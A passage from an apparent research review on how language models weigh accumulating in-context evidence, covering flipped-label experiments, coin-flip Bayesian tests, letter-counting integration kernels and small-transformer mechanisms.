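Many more studies have examined a harmless disposition, the habit of using labels in their ordinary sense. Researchers swap the labels in every example, so that happy sentences are labeled "negative" and sad ones "positive", and then check whether the model uses the swapped labels for a new sentence. The model can already tell happy sentences from sad ones, so only its use of the labels has to change.

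Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested models with flipped labels on six two-label tasks, using 16 examples per label, or 32 in all. They scored the answers against the ordinary labels, so a model that flips perfectly would have an accuracy of zero. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it gave the flipped label 77.5% of the time. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. GPT-3 and the smaller models in other families never fell significantly below 50%, the level of random guessing. Wei's team concluded that only large models can override what they learned in training, but an experiment with a single prompt length can't distinguish a model that never flips from one that needs 40 examples.

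Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured how the performance of Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models changed as the number of examples grew from zero to the most the context window could hold. Accuracy on flipped labels rose significantly above guessing, and they dispute the claim that small models ignore such labels. However, the models remained less certain than they were with ordinary labels, and their certainty levelled off. They measured certainty with entropy, which is zero when a model is sure of its answer. On film reviews, the gap in entropy between flipped and ordinary labels was 0.52 for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and 0.17 with 70 billion. On news topics the larger model had the larger gap, 1.00 against 0.75. They concluded that examples cannot fully overcome preferences from pretraining.

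The log-odds equation predicts no such plateau. The probability of the flipped answer may have a ceiling, or the evidence may grow so slowly, perhaps as ln N, that the curve looks flat within a short context window. A further experiment supports the ceiling explanation. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped when the prompt contained few examples, but made no difference once it contained enough. If there were no ceiling and the instruction raised the log-odds by a constant amount, it should have kept helping for as long as the models remained uncertain. However, the examples may instead have made the instruction redundant.

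*Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) tested in-context learning with hundreds and thousands of examples. Bigelow's team adopted one of its flipped-label tasks, which uses sentences of financial news labelled positive, neutral or negative. They rotated the three labels, so that each took the meaning of another, and steered the model between the ordinary and rotated meanings. The model learned the rotated labels, but it needed substantially more examples than for the personas. The log-odds equation predicted the probability of the rotated label with a correlation of 0.96 on held-out data.

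There are six ways to assign three labels to three meanings. One example rules out four of them, and a second example with a different meaning leaves only one. A perfect learner that considered all six equally likely would therefore need only two such examples. The model needed far more, so it must have started with a strong preference for the ordinary labels, learned little from each example, or both.

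### Can small models flip labels at all?

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, concludes that small models cannot flip their labels, at least with a few examples. He tested eight open models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, using up to eight examples. His main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero, which counts answers that match both the true label and the inverted one. No answer can match both, since the inverted label for "positive" is "negative". The rate would be zero even for a model that flipped every label, so it provides no evidence about whether models can flip labels.

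The share of answers that match the inverted label is more informative. Without examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an accuracy of 90.4% on one film-review dataset and 92.4% on another, so it gave the inverted label less than 10% of the time. With eight examples, it gave the inverted label for 52.6% of reviews in the first dataset and 51.6% in the second. This is a large change, but random guessing would give 50%, so it does not show that the model had learned the inverted rule.

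A result near 50% could mean that the model has flipped its answers to about half of the reviews and is close to flipping the rest. It could also mean that the model has stopped relating the labels to the reviews, for instance by giving nearly every review the same label. The log-odds equation describes only the first case. Testing longer prompts would show which case applies.

On the first dataset, the share of inverted labels rose from 9.6% to 52.6%, an increase of about 2.3 in log-odds if the shares are treated as probabilities. Krishna Kumar reports that a single inverted example reduced accuracy on film reviews by 5 to 10 percentage points. Together, these figures roughly imply a discount exponent d between 0.2 and 0.5. The equation then predicts that between 92% and 99% of answers would follow the inverted labels after 32 examples. If the labels had only lost their connection to the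 reviews, the share would stay near 50%. GPT-3 was still near 50% after 32 examples, but it is an older model. Bigelow's success with rotated labels suggests that Llama-3.1-8B, at least, can exceed 50%.

On two other datasets, the same model's answers fit the equation poorly. In a task with four news topics, inverted examples reduced accuracy from 76.0% to 43.9%, but only 20.8% of answers matched the inverted label, less than the 25% expected from guessing. The remaining 35.3% matched neither rule, so the model had partly abandoned the old rule without adopting the new one.

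In the other task, the model had to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The inverted examples raised accuracy from 40.6% to 71.6%, so the share of inverted answers fell from 59.4% to 28.4%. A positive evidence rate cannot produce this fall. Krishna Kumar suggests that even wrongly labelled examples give a model useful information when it starts with a weak grasp of the task. The log-odds equation leaves out this effect, which may distort the first few points of a learning curve.

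*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) found that even smaller models respond to flipped labels. It tested seven models of about 1 billion parameters each with up to 32 examples. Three were transformers and two were state-space models, which compress everything they have read into a running state of fixed size. The other two combined both designs. All seven improved at giving the flipped labels, and their learning curves had similar shapes, although the transformers gained the most.

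Wang's team measured improvement over a prompt with no examples. A model that went from 10% to 40% flipped answers would count as improving even though it still mostly used the ordinary labels. The results indicate a positive evidence rate but don't locate the crossover point. The similar curves also come from different mechanisms. A state-space model has to carry forward a summary of the examples, much like an accumulator, whereas a transformer can attend to each example directly.

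### Comparing the counts

| Disposition | Model | Year and study | Examples needed | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting malign personality traits | Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B | 2024, Anil and colleagues | About 128 or fewer | Model adopts the persona |
| Rejecting malign traits and nihilistic beliefs | Llama-3.1-8B | 2025, Bigelow and colleagues | Fewer than 128 | Probability of the persona's answer passes 50% |
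| The same | Llama-3.1-70B | 2025, Bigelow and colleagues | A few | Model begins to match the persona |
| Affirming positive traits | Llama-3.1-8B | 2025, Bigelow and colleagues | None | Persona's answer is already the default |
| Ordinary use of three financial labels | Llama-3.1-8B | 2025, Bigelow and colleagues | Substantially more than for the personas | Probability of the rotated label |
| Ordinary use of two labels | text-davinci-002 | 2023, Wei and colleagues | 32 or fewer | 77.5% of answers use the flipped label |
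| The same | GPT-3 | 2023, Wei and colleagues | More than 32, if it flips at all | Flipped answers significantly above 50% |
| Ordinary use of two film-review labels | Llama-3.1-8B | 2025, Krishna Kumar | About 8 to reach chance level | 52% to 53% of answers use the flipped label |

The counts give only a rough ranking, because the studies define success differently and several tested only one prompt length or stopped early. Model size clearly matters, since the two Llama models' results differed on the same questionnaires. The disposition also matters, since Llama-3.1-8B learned the personas much faster than the rotated labels.

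### Low starting point, low rate or missing hypothesis?

A disposition could take many examples to flip because the new behaviour starts far from the threshold or because each example adds little evidence. The model may also have no hypothesis corresponding to the new behaviour for the examples to support.

Meaningless labels help distinguish a low starting point from a low rate. If "A" and "B" replace "positive" and "negative", training gives the model little basis for preferring either assignment, so the log-odds start near zero and the speed of learning depends mainly on the rate. Kossen and colleagues found that models learned both assignments of such labels equally easily. The models learned these labels more slowly than ordinary labels but faster than flipped ones, as expected if flipped labels have the lowest starting point.

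Wei and colleagues studied the effect of instruction tuning by comparing PaLM with its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM. Flan-PaLM was better at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", and its smallest version outperformed the corresponding PaLM by 9.6%. But it was worse than PaLM at learning flipped labels, and no version of Flan-PaLM did better than guessing. The log-odds equation can explain both results if instruction tuning raised the evidence rate but lowered the starting point of the flipped labels even further.

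As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the evidence grows as √N and that instruction tuning raises γ from 0.5 to 0.6. Suppose also that flipped labels start at −4 before tuning and −6 after it, while meaningless labels start at zero both before and after.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right meaningless label after 32 examples | 94% | 97% |
| Probability of the flipped label after 32 examples | 24% | 7% |
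| Examples needed to flip the labels | 64 | 100 |

Neither version flips its labels within 32 examples, but both would in a longer prompt. This explanation assumes the rate is the same for flipped and meaningless labels, which Wei's experiments did not establish. Instruction tuning also does not always prevent flipping, since text-davinci-002 flipped even though it had been trained to follow instructions.

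Small models also seem to have a low evidence rate. In Wei's experiments, small models lost much more accuracy than large models when meaningless labels replaced ordinary ones, even though there was no contrary habit to overcome. Larger models also gained more from each additional example.

If the model lacks the right hypothesis, more examples in the prompt should barely help, but retraining might. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, by Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), includes a task that fits this description. The model sees 20 ones and zeros and has to write "Even" or "Odd" for each digit. With 300 examples in its prompt, Google's Gemma-2 27B struggled to get even 2% of the sequences completely right. After fine-tuning on about 100 examples, it got all of them right. About 30 were enough when the fine-tuning prompts themselves contained examples.

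The same study tested flipped answers to a yes/no question about whether a set of directions leads back to where it began. Gemma-2 27B performed very poorly when it had only the examples in its prompt. Both kinds of fine-tuning worked better, especially the kind that used prompts containing examples. This resembles the digit task, but a missing hypothesis is a less convincing explanation here, because both fine-tuning methods improved significantly when the researchers added an instruction to reverse every answer. The model therefore seems able to represent reversed answers, and the difficulty is probably a low starting point or a low rate of accumulation. The improvement from fine-tuning cannot show which, because changing the weights can affect both.

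More recent models also benefit from longer lists of examples. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL, a family of models that answer questions about images, on pictures that contradict what the models learned to expect. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, and the larger models were still improving between 16 and 32. The versions with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters improved more on complex items than on simple ones. Examples that only taught the answer format should have helped equally with both, so these models were probably also learning to rely on the image instead of their expectations.

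### Long conversations and reading

Most long prompts are not lists of matching examples. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' answers to a question, which they call "stated beliefs", changed after the models held a conversation or read documents. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9%. In another experiment, after reading political texts of up to 80,000 words, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to survey questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%.

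Some of these changes may be random, since a model can give different answers when asked the same question twice. GPT-5's answers to the political questions probably vary little at random, because it changed only 1.7% of them after researching political figures on the web. Reading also generally moved the models' answers towards the politics of the text, which random variation would not do.

The effect of conversation length depended on what the researchers measured. When one model tried to persuade another over two to ten rounds, stated beliefs changed early and then stabilised, but the models' choices of action, such as which tool to use for a task, kept changing as the conversation grew. Different behaviours can therefore flip at different points in the same conversation, so there is no single crossover point.

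Political texts had similarly mixed effects. With conservative books, more answers changed as the reading grew from 5,000 to 20,000 to 80,000 tokens. With progressive books, answers tended to change early or not at all. This difference fits the accumulation account, because the models mostly gave progressive answers to begin with, so conservative answers had a lower starting point and should have needed more evidence. The account less easily explains why answers that had not changed early usually stayed the same through a much longer progressive text, unless the additional text provided almost no evidence on those questions.

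It is also unclear what should count as a piece of evidence. Geng's team masked the sentences most relevant to each survey topic, expecting the shifts to shrink if those sentences caused them. With conservative texts, Grok 4's shift was 86.7% with 10 sentences masked and 90.0% with 200. With progressive texts, it rose from 73.3% with 10 masked to 83.3% with 100, then fell to 53.4% with 200. The team concludes that a text's general framing matters more than specific information about the topic.

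If so, neither the number of relevant sentences nor the number of arguments can simply replace N in the log-odds equation. Text length in tokens might work better, but testing this would require the probability of each answer at several lengths. Counting changed answers would miss answers that moved towards the threshold without crossing it.

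## Do language models weigh each piece of evidence as an accumulator should?

An ideal accumulator gives equally informative examples the same weight wherever they appear in the prompt. Many-shot experiments can't show whether a language model does this, because all their examples support the new behaviour. Such experiments measure only the total evidence, and very different weightings can produce the same total.

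Evidence that grows as γ√N, as in the earlier worked case, fits both versions of the discount exponent. Early examples may count most, or all examples may count equally, with a discount on their total that increases as the prompt grows. The same growth also fits a third possibility, that the latest example always counts most and older ones fade as more text follows. All three give the same learning curve until the prompt includes contrary examples. The table adds such examples at the end of the prompt, and its last column uses the worked case, with b = −6 and γ = 0.5.

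| Weighting | Evidence from 32 supporting examples | Evidence from 16 supporting examples, then 16 contrary ones | Contrary examples needed to undo the change after 256 supporting ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early examples count most | 5.66γ | 2.34γ | 144 |
| All examples count equally | 5.66γ | 0 | 48 |
| Late examples count most | 5.66γ | −2.34γ | 5 |

The weighting therefore matters a great deal for how easily a model returns to its trained disposition, and only mixed evidence can reveal it.

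### Counting letters

Xue and colleagues use letter-counting games, in which the evidence is mixed but the right answer is known. The model is given two target letters, such as E and H, and has to say which appears more often. The letters then arrive one per conversational turn. Each E should raise a running count by one and each H should lower it by one, so every target letter should have the same weight. The standard game has 40 letters, 22 of one kind and 18 of the other. Other versions have 20 or 60 letters, a narrower or wider margin, or irrelevant letters mixed in.

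The researchers made the model wait until the last letter, then obtained two answers from the same conversation, one given directly and one after written reasoning. They tested seven models from the Qwen, Gemma, Nemotron and Inkling families, each using at most 12 billion parameters per token.

To measure the weight of each position, they fitted an *integration kernel*:

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_T·x_T

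Here y is the final log-odds of one target letter against the other, and b is any bias that does not depend on the evidence. Each x is +1 for one target letter, −1 for the other, and 0 for an irrelevant letter. The weight w₁₀, for example, is the evidence that a target letter in the tenth position contributes. For a perfect counter, a plot of the weights is a flat line.

Direct answers were close to chance. The average surprise of the correct answer was near 0.69, the value for a random guess, and fell below it only in the two conditions with the widest margins. Performance also got worse as the sequences grew from 20 to 60 letters, even though the margin grew from 2 to 6. An accumulator with equal weights should have found the longer games easier, because the margin grows faster than the random error from adding up noisy steps. The kernels show that the models instead gave a little extra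 weight to the first letters, hardly any to most of the sequence, and by far the most to the last few letters.

Written reasoning improved the answers at every length and margin, and made the weights nearly uniform. In the examples the researchers inspected, the model typically went through the letters again, wrote down counts, and based its answer on them. The length of the reasoning depended much more on the number of letters than on how close the counts were. The models were evidently recounting the letters, though they might also have already had an internal count that they failed to use when answering directly.

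Xue and colleagues also tested whether practice helps. Models played ten games of 20 letters in one conversation, answered without reasoning, and were told after each game whether they were right. They could answer early, but in about 88% of games they saw every letter. Over the ten games, they assigned less probability to the correct answer, became more confident in their choices, and gave more weight to the final letter. Feedback may not have caused this decline, because the conversation also grew longer with every game.

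This preference for recent letters fits neither version of the discount exponent described earlier, because neither gives late examples more weight than early ones. But it could still produce the usual many-shot curve, as in the last row of the table above. The kernel can't show why old letters count for less. Their influence might fade after the model reads them, or the model might give them little weight from the start. Deciding which letter is more frequent is also a different task from adopting a persona, so the same kernel may not apply to many-shot prompts.

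Not all models show a recency effect, either. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had people and models look for the one button among four that showed red 90% of the time, while the others showed red 50% of the time. Players had to name the button after 2 to 15 presses of their own choosing. The researchers fitted a memory parameter to each player's choices. Zero means that all the evidence counts equally, a positive value that old evidence fades, and a negative value that early evidence dominates. Weak models had values on both sides of zero, although the estimates are unreliable for models that choose almost at random.

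Extended reasoning moved the parameter towards zero and greatly increased how much models gained from additional evidence. Between games with 2 presses and games with 15, the success rate rose by an average of 40 percentage points for models using extended reasoning, but by about 3 points for models that answered with a single token.

### What a belief predicts and what it is worth

Two beliefs can make the same prediction and still respond differently to new evidence. Suppose an observer begins with no opinion about how often a coin lands heads. After k heads in n tosses, the observer should give heads a probability of (k+1)/(n+2) on the next toss. That probability is 50% after 1 head in 2 tosses and also after 20 heads in 40. One more head raises it to 60% after the short run but only to 51% after the long one.

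This difference does not arise in Wald's test, where both hypotheses are fixed. A head adds the same amount to the log-odds after 2 tosses as after 40, so the current log-odds summarise all the evidence. An observer who doesn't know the coin's rate needs two running totals, one for heads and one for tails.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call what a belief currently predicts its *content*, and the number of new observations it is worth its *weight*. To measure the weight, they give a model evidence in which a share π of the tosses are heads. They then add m new tosses, of which a share κ are heads, and fit

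prediction = c + a·π + S·κ

The slope a measures the influence of the old evidence, and S measures the influence of the new tosses. The weight, in observations, is

w = m·a/S

Suppose an ideal observer has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more. Its predicted probability of heads is (old heads + new heads + 1)/82, so a is 64/82, or 0.78, and S is 16/82, or 0.195. The weight w is 16 × 0.78/0.195, or 64, which is correct for 64 old tosses. When Llama-3.1-8B predicted the next toss, S was 0.36, almost twice the ideal value, and the 64 old tosses counted as only 17, which implies that a was about 0.38, half the ideal value. Because w is a ratio, it would still be 64 for a model that made the right updates but shrank all its probabilities towards 50%.

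The researchers tested nine open models with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters. They presented 64 coin tosses either as a full record of heads and tails or as a summary that stated only the two counts. Both contain the same evidence about the coin, so both should be worth 64 observations. When the models stated an estimate without reasoning, the record was worth 20 to 53 observations and the summary 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

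The wording of the final question also changed the weight. One version asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, and the other asked for the probability of heads on the next toss. An ideal observer would base both answers on the same belief.

| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
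| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Even the layout of the text affected how strongly Llama-3.1-8B's prediction of the next toss responded to 16 new tosses. The prediction responded almost twice as strongly as it should have when the new tosses began on a new line, and not at all when they continued on the same line as the old record.

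A trained disposition may not have a fixed resistance to evidence. With no earlier tosses in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's default expectation about the coin carried as much weight as 14 observed tosses when the model predicted the next toss, and 887 when it estimated the number of heads in 100 tosses. The number of examples needed to override a model's default expectation can therefore depend heavily on how the experimenter asks for its answer.

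Li and colleagues suggest that the models estimate the answer afresh from the text each time rather than keeping a count of the evidence behind a belief, so the apparent weight of the evidence depends on what the models recover when they reread it. Written reasoning supports this account. When three of the models wrote down the old and new counts before answering, 64 observations carried the weight of 58 to 67, whether presented as a record or a summary. The answers followed the written counts even when the counts were wrong.

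Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both the record and the summary a weight close to 64. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the record. The researchers could read only these models' replies, so the good results may depend on hidden reasoning, which users cannot switch off in Claude Opus 5.5.

Steering offers another test, because it can make a model predict something without any observations to support it. The researchers added a vector to the model's activity at the end of a record of 16 tosses, so that the model predicted heads more or less often than the record justified. They did this only once, whereas Bigelow and colleagues steered the model throughout the prompt and shifted its log-odds by a constant amount. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, 16 new tosses removed most of the steered belief. At most 12% of it remained in Llama and 24%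 in Qwen, compared with 42% and 43% of a belief based on a real record. An unrelated passage of the same length about a library did not remove the steered belief, so the new tosses were responsible. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the steered belief lasted longer than one based on a real record. Most of this model's layers carry forward a summary of earlier text instead of attending to the text itself.

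### Coin flips and forgetting

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion from a similar test in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They measured the probability that open models give to heads after a list of flips. All the models started with a bias towards heads. Telling them the coin's true bias had little effect on versions without instruction tuning, which usually still gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%. Showing the models actual flips worked much better, with three flips bringing the predictions noticeably closer to the truth, although 100 did not remove the error completely.

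The researchers then switched coins after 50 flips, from one that lands heads 75% of the time to one that lands heads 25% of the time, and continued for another 50 flips. They compared the models with a Bayesian observer that keeps running totals of heads and tails. The models followed the same general pattern as the observer but adapted to the new coin faster. In some cases, the fit became almost perfect when the observer multiplied both totals by a constant slightly below 1 before adding each new flip, so that old flips gradually counted for less.

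Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly follow Bayes' rule and that most of their errors come from poor starting beliefs. But a slight decay per flip has a large effect over a long list. With a decay factor of 0.96, a flip retains only 13% of its weight after 50 more flips. An observer with this factor would give a record of 64 tosses in Li and colleagues' test a weight of about 16, close to the 17 measured in Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies therefore agree better than their conclusions suggest, although forgetting alone cannot explain why a line break matters.

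Li and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a changing coin. In three models, the slope of the prediction on the last 50 flips exceeded its slope on the first 50 by 0.66 to 1.02. A difference of 0 would mean that both halves counted equally, and a model that used only the second half would be expected to show a difference of 1.

Forgetting can be sensible when, for example, a coin's bias may change, because old flips are then less informative and an ideal observer would discount them. Ordinary documents also move from one topic to another, so a model trained on them may have learned that recent text is usually the best guide to what comes next. Discounting earlier letters would still be a mistake in the letter-counting games, whose instructions make every letter equally relevant.

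The size of the updates may also depend on the size of the model. In *BayesBench* (2026), models saw 100 flips, one per turn, from coins that land heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Their predictions usually moved in the right direction. Small models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 100%.

### The martingale test

The martingale property is that a Bayesian forecast should not drift on average. A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. After 7 heads in 10 tosses of a coin whose chance of heads is fixed, a Bayesian forecaster gives heads a probability of 8/12, or 66.7%. Another head would raise it to 9/13, or 69.2%, and a tail would lower it to 8/13, or 61.5%. Since the forecaster considers a head twice as probable as a tail, the average of the possible new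 forecasts is still 66.7%.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* found that forecasts drift over long sequences, and it illustrates the danger with a clinical trial. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and asks a language model to generate the other 50, many times over, to decide whether to stop the trial early. The invented patients add no information, so they should not change the forecast on average. If they do, the decision may depend on how many patients the model invents. The paper reports violations of this rule in Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are all old models now.

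Falck, Wang and Holmes therefore reject the Bayesian hypothesis, but they assume that a Bayesian model would expect the coin's bias to stay the same. A forecaster who expected the coin to become more biased over time would make predictions that drift, and could still be following Bayes' rule. The violations show only that the models do not treat the data as draws from a fixed source.

A model could pass the test without weighing evidence equally. The forgetful observer in the previous section passes it exactly, even though it counts recent flips more than old ones. If its totals are 8 for heads and 4 for tails and its decay factor is 0.9, a head changes the forecast to 8.2/11.8, or 69.5%, and a tail changes it to 7.2/11.8, or 61.0%. The average is again 66.7%.

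Equal weighting requires a stronger condition, exchangeability, under which the order of the observations does not affect their joint probability. Bruno de Finetti showed in 1929 that, under mild conditions, exchangeable predictions are equivalent to Bayesian inference about independent draws from a fixed but unknown source. Integration kernels are better than the martingale test at detecting failures of exchangeability because they measure the effect of position directly.

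### Reliable and unreliable evidence

Real evidence varies in quality, so an accumulator also has to give reliable evidence more weight. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, tested this with tasks such as judging the relative lengths of two lines. Nine models received a text version of each problem, an image, or both. If the errors of the two estimates are independent, the best weighted average gives the text a weight of

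(1/σ²_text) / (1/σ²_text + 1/σ²_image)

where each σ² is the variance of the estimates from that source. If the errors from the image are typically three times as large as those from the text, the text should get 90% of the weight.

Many models relied less on the image when the researchers blurred it, as a Bayesian observer would. Given both text and image, Llama-4 Maverick made smaller errors than the best weighted average of the two would, which suggests that it combined them in a more complicated way. GPT-5 Mini could work out distances in a maze almost perfectly from text, but when it also received the image, it did worse than it should have because it gave the less reliable image too much weight.

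These results show that some models can judge the relative reliability of two sources, but not that they add up evidence correctly over a long prompt. The study's main measure of Bayesian behaviour is also lenient. Ma and colleagues checked whether a model relied more on its prior expectations when it should, but not whether the change was the right size.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 16 experimental results that bore on a biological hypothesis, such as whether a drug reduces the activity of a particular gene. The models stated the probability of the hypothesis after each new result. On average, supporting results raised the log-odds, contrary results lowered them, and inconclusive ones had little effect. The main problem was the size of the updates.

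But the changes were too large. The researchers compared each change in log-odds with how often the hypotheses turned out to be correct. For Qwen3-30B answering without reasoning, the outcomes justified only 13% of the change, so a result that multiplied the stated odds by 10 should have multiplied them by about 1.35. The changes were also too large for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but by a smaller margin.

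The study also tested additivity, the defining property of an accumulator. It compared the combined effect of a supporting and a contrary result with the sum of their separate effects. For Qwen3-30B without reasoning, the two typically differed by a factor of 5.7 in the odds. Some of this difference may not be error, because the effects of two related experiments need not add up exactly.

Igoe and colleagues greatly reduced both problems by training Qwen3-30B on hypotheses with known answers, using a score that rewards accurate probabilities. After training, the version that stated its probability without reasoning changed it by nearly the right amount, and the outcomes justified 89% of these changes. The discrepancy in the additivity test fell to less than a factor of 1.26. Xue's team found that written reasoning can correct uneven weights, and this result suggests that models can also learn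 to weigh evidence well when they answer directly. But the evidence comes from lists of at most 16 results, so it does not show whether this training would make weights uniform in prompts with hundreds of examples.

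## Is there an accumulator inside the network?

Behaviour alone can't show how a network combines evidence. An internal accumulator would be a quantity in the network's activity that rises with each supporting example, falls with each contrary one, and drives the answer. A transformer's design makes such a quantity awkward to build.

A transformer keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token in the prompt. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, so the vector carries forward what earlier layers added. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens, while each feed-forward layer computes its update from the vector at a single position.

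An attention head scores each token it can read. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that always add up to 1, so the head's output is a weighted average of what it reads.

### Why averaging loses the count

Suppose each example of the new behaviour is stored as +1, each contrary example as −1, and a head weights them all equally. Two supporting examples give an output of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and ten also give 10 × 0.1 = 1. When the evidence is mixed, the output likewise depends on the proportion of supporting examples, not the total number of examples.

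*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves a general version of this. A transformer with no positional information, in which every token can attend to every other, represents the sequences "10" and "1100" identically because it preserves only the ratio of ones to zeros. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) describes a standard transformer that failed to learn a counting task, and suggests softmax as the cause. The feed-forward layer couldn't undo the effect of softmax because it had no information about how many items the head had averaged.

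Language models do have information about position, and each token can read only the text up to that point, so the proof does not apply to them directly. They also usually have a special marker at the start of the text, which they can use to recover the count. If a head gives this marker eight times the weight of one example, the marker's share of the attention after n examples is 8/(8+n), which is 80% after two examples, 44% after ten and 7.4% after 100. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) found this solution in trained networks that read 32 tokens at a time. The marker's share encoded the count, and the feed-forward layer converted it into a number.

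This method becomes less precise as the prompt grows. A third example lowers the marker's share by 7.3 percentage points, but the 101st lowers it by only 0.07. A network that counts examples this way may barely distinguish 100 examples from 101, which may be one reason later examples carry less weight.

A network can also use position to recover a count. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) gives a construction in which a head spreads its attention evenly and so computes the fraction of tokens that meet some condition. If the network also encodes how many tokens it has read, it can multiply the fraction by that number, so that a quarter of 40 tokens gives a count of ten.

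The network would run out of layers if each example passed a running total on to the next. A token can use only what earlier tokens held in the layer below, so a model with 32 layers, such as Llama-3.1-8B, can pass a total along about 32 times at most. Written reasoning removes this limit because each token the model writes goes back in at the bottom layer. This may be partly why reasoning helped so much in the letter-counting games.

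### Forty-five small transformers

In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) studied transformers small enough to analyze internally. They trained 45 of them, each with 4,051 parameters, on groups of three symbols. In every group, a fair coin flip sets the sign of one symbol, the "parent", to plus or minus. Each of the two "child" symbols matches the parent's sign with a probability of 70%, 80% or 90%, depending on which of three alphabets the group uses. The symbols appear in random order, so the network often sees one or both children before it has to predict the parent.

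If the children are 80% reliable, one plus child adds ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, to the log-odds that the parent is plus. Two plus children add 2.77, which makes a plus parent 94% probable, and a plus and a minus cancel out. For one alphabet, the researchers never trained the network to predict the parent after both children, which let them test whether it had learned a general way to combine evidence.

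Only one attention layer in each network was useful, and it averaged the symbols. Each symbol in a pair contributed 0.54 to 0.57 times as much to the residual stream as it did alone, compared with 0.5 for an exact average and 1 for a sum. The belief about the parent, which was represented by a direction in the residual stream, therefore had only three values: plus, minus, and zero when the children disagreed. A second child that agreed with the first did not change the belief, so the belief reflected the sign of the evidence but not its amount.

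Yet the networks' predictions did become more confident after a second agreeing child, because a later step restored the count. Just before the output, *layer normalisation* rescales the whole vector to a standard size. Besides the belief, the vector contains a record of which symbols have appeared. The directions for the three symbols add up to zero, so the average of any two is half as long as the third and points the opposite way. The record is therefore shorter after two symbols than after one, which makes the whole vector smaller, and rescaling it enlarges the belief. If the overall size fell by half and the belief stayed the same, the log-odds would double, as Bayes' rule requires.

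In the case the researchers left out of training, the vector shrank only 67% as much as in the other alphabets, and the log-odds fell short of double. The networks had learned a general but inexact method.

Mohammadpour and Franke also changed the belief artificially. The same change moved the parent's log-odds further after two children than after one. After one child, it also changed the prediction for the other child by about the right amount. With 80% reliability, for example, a network that assigns 80% probability to a plus parent should assign 68% to a plus child. So the belief drives the predictions, but a researcher who examined only the belief would have concluded that the network could not distinguish one clue from two. Researchers could make the same mistake with a large model if it stores the sign and amount of the evidence separately.

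These networks never had to combine more than two clues, and their solution depends on there being exactly three symbols. Averaging followed by rescaling could also affect long prompts, though this is a guess the study did not test. Suppose every example contributes a common part of length 1 that represents the new behaviour, and an unrelated part of length 10 that differs between examples. Averaging n examples leaves the common part at 1 and shrinks the unrelated part to 10/√n. After rescaling the average to length 1, the common part measures 0.10 with one example, 0.20 with four, 0.37 with 16, 0.62 with 64 and 0.85 with 256. It grows roughly as √n at first, like evidence with a discount exponent of 0.5, and then levels off.

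### Small transformers that match exact posteriors

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) reports a much closer match to Bayes' rule. Its main networks have about 2.7 million parameters and six or nine layers. In one task, the network has to work out a secret code that assigns each of 20 symbols a different partner. After 15 pairs have been revealed, five partners remain, all equally probable for the next symbol, so the correct uncertainty is 2.3 bits. The network's uncertainty differed from the correct value by an average of 0.003 bits over the task. It could not have memorised the codes, because there are more than two billion billion.

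The other main task has a hidden state that jumps randomly among five possibilities and emits a symbol at each step. The rules for the jumps and symbols are new in every sequence and appear at its start. The researchers trained the network on 20 steps and tested it on up to 50. The average error was 0.000075 bits at 20 steps, 0.0125 at 30 and 0.0288 at 50. The error grew nearly 400-fold but was still small at 50 steps, and it rose smoothly, with no jump after step 20. Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence of a general procedure that does not depend on position.

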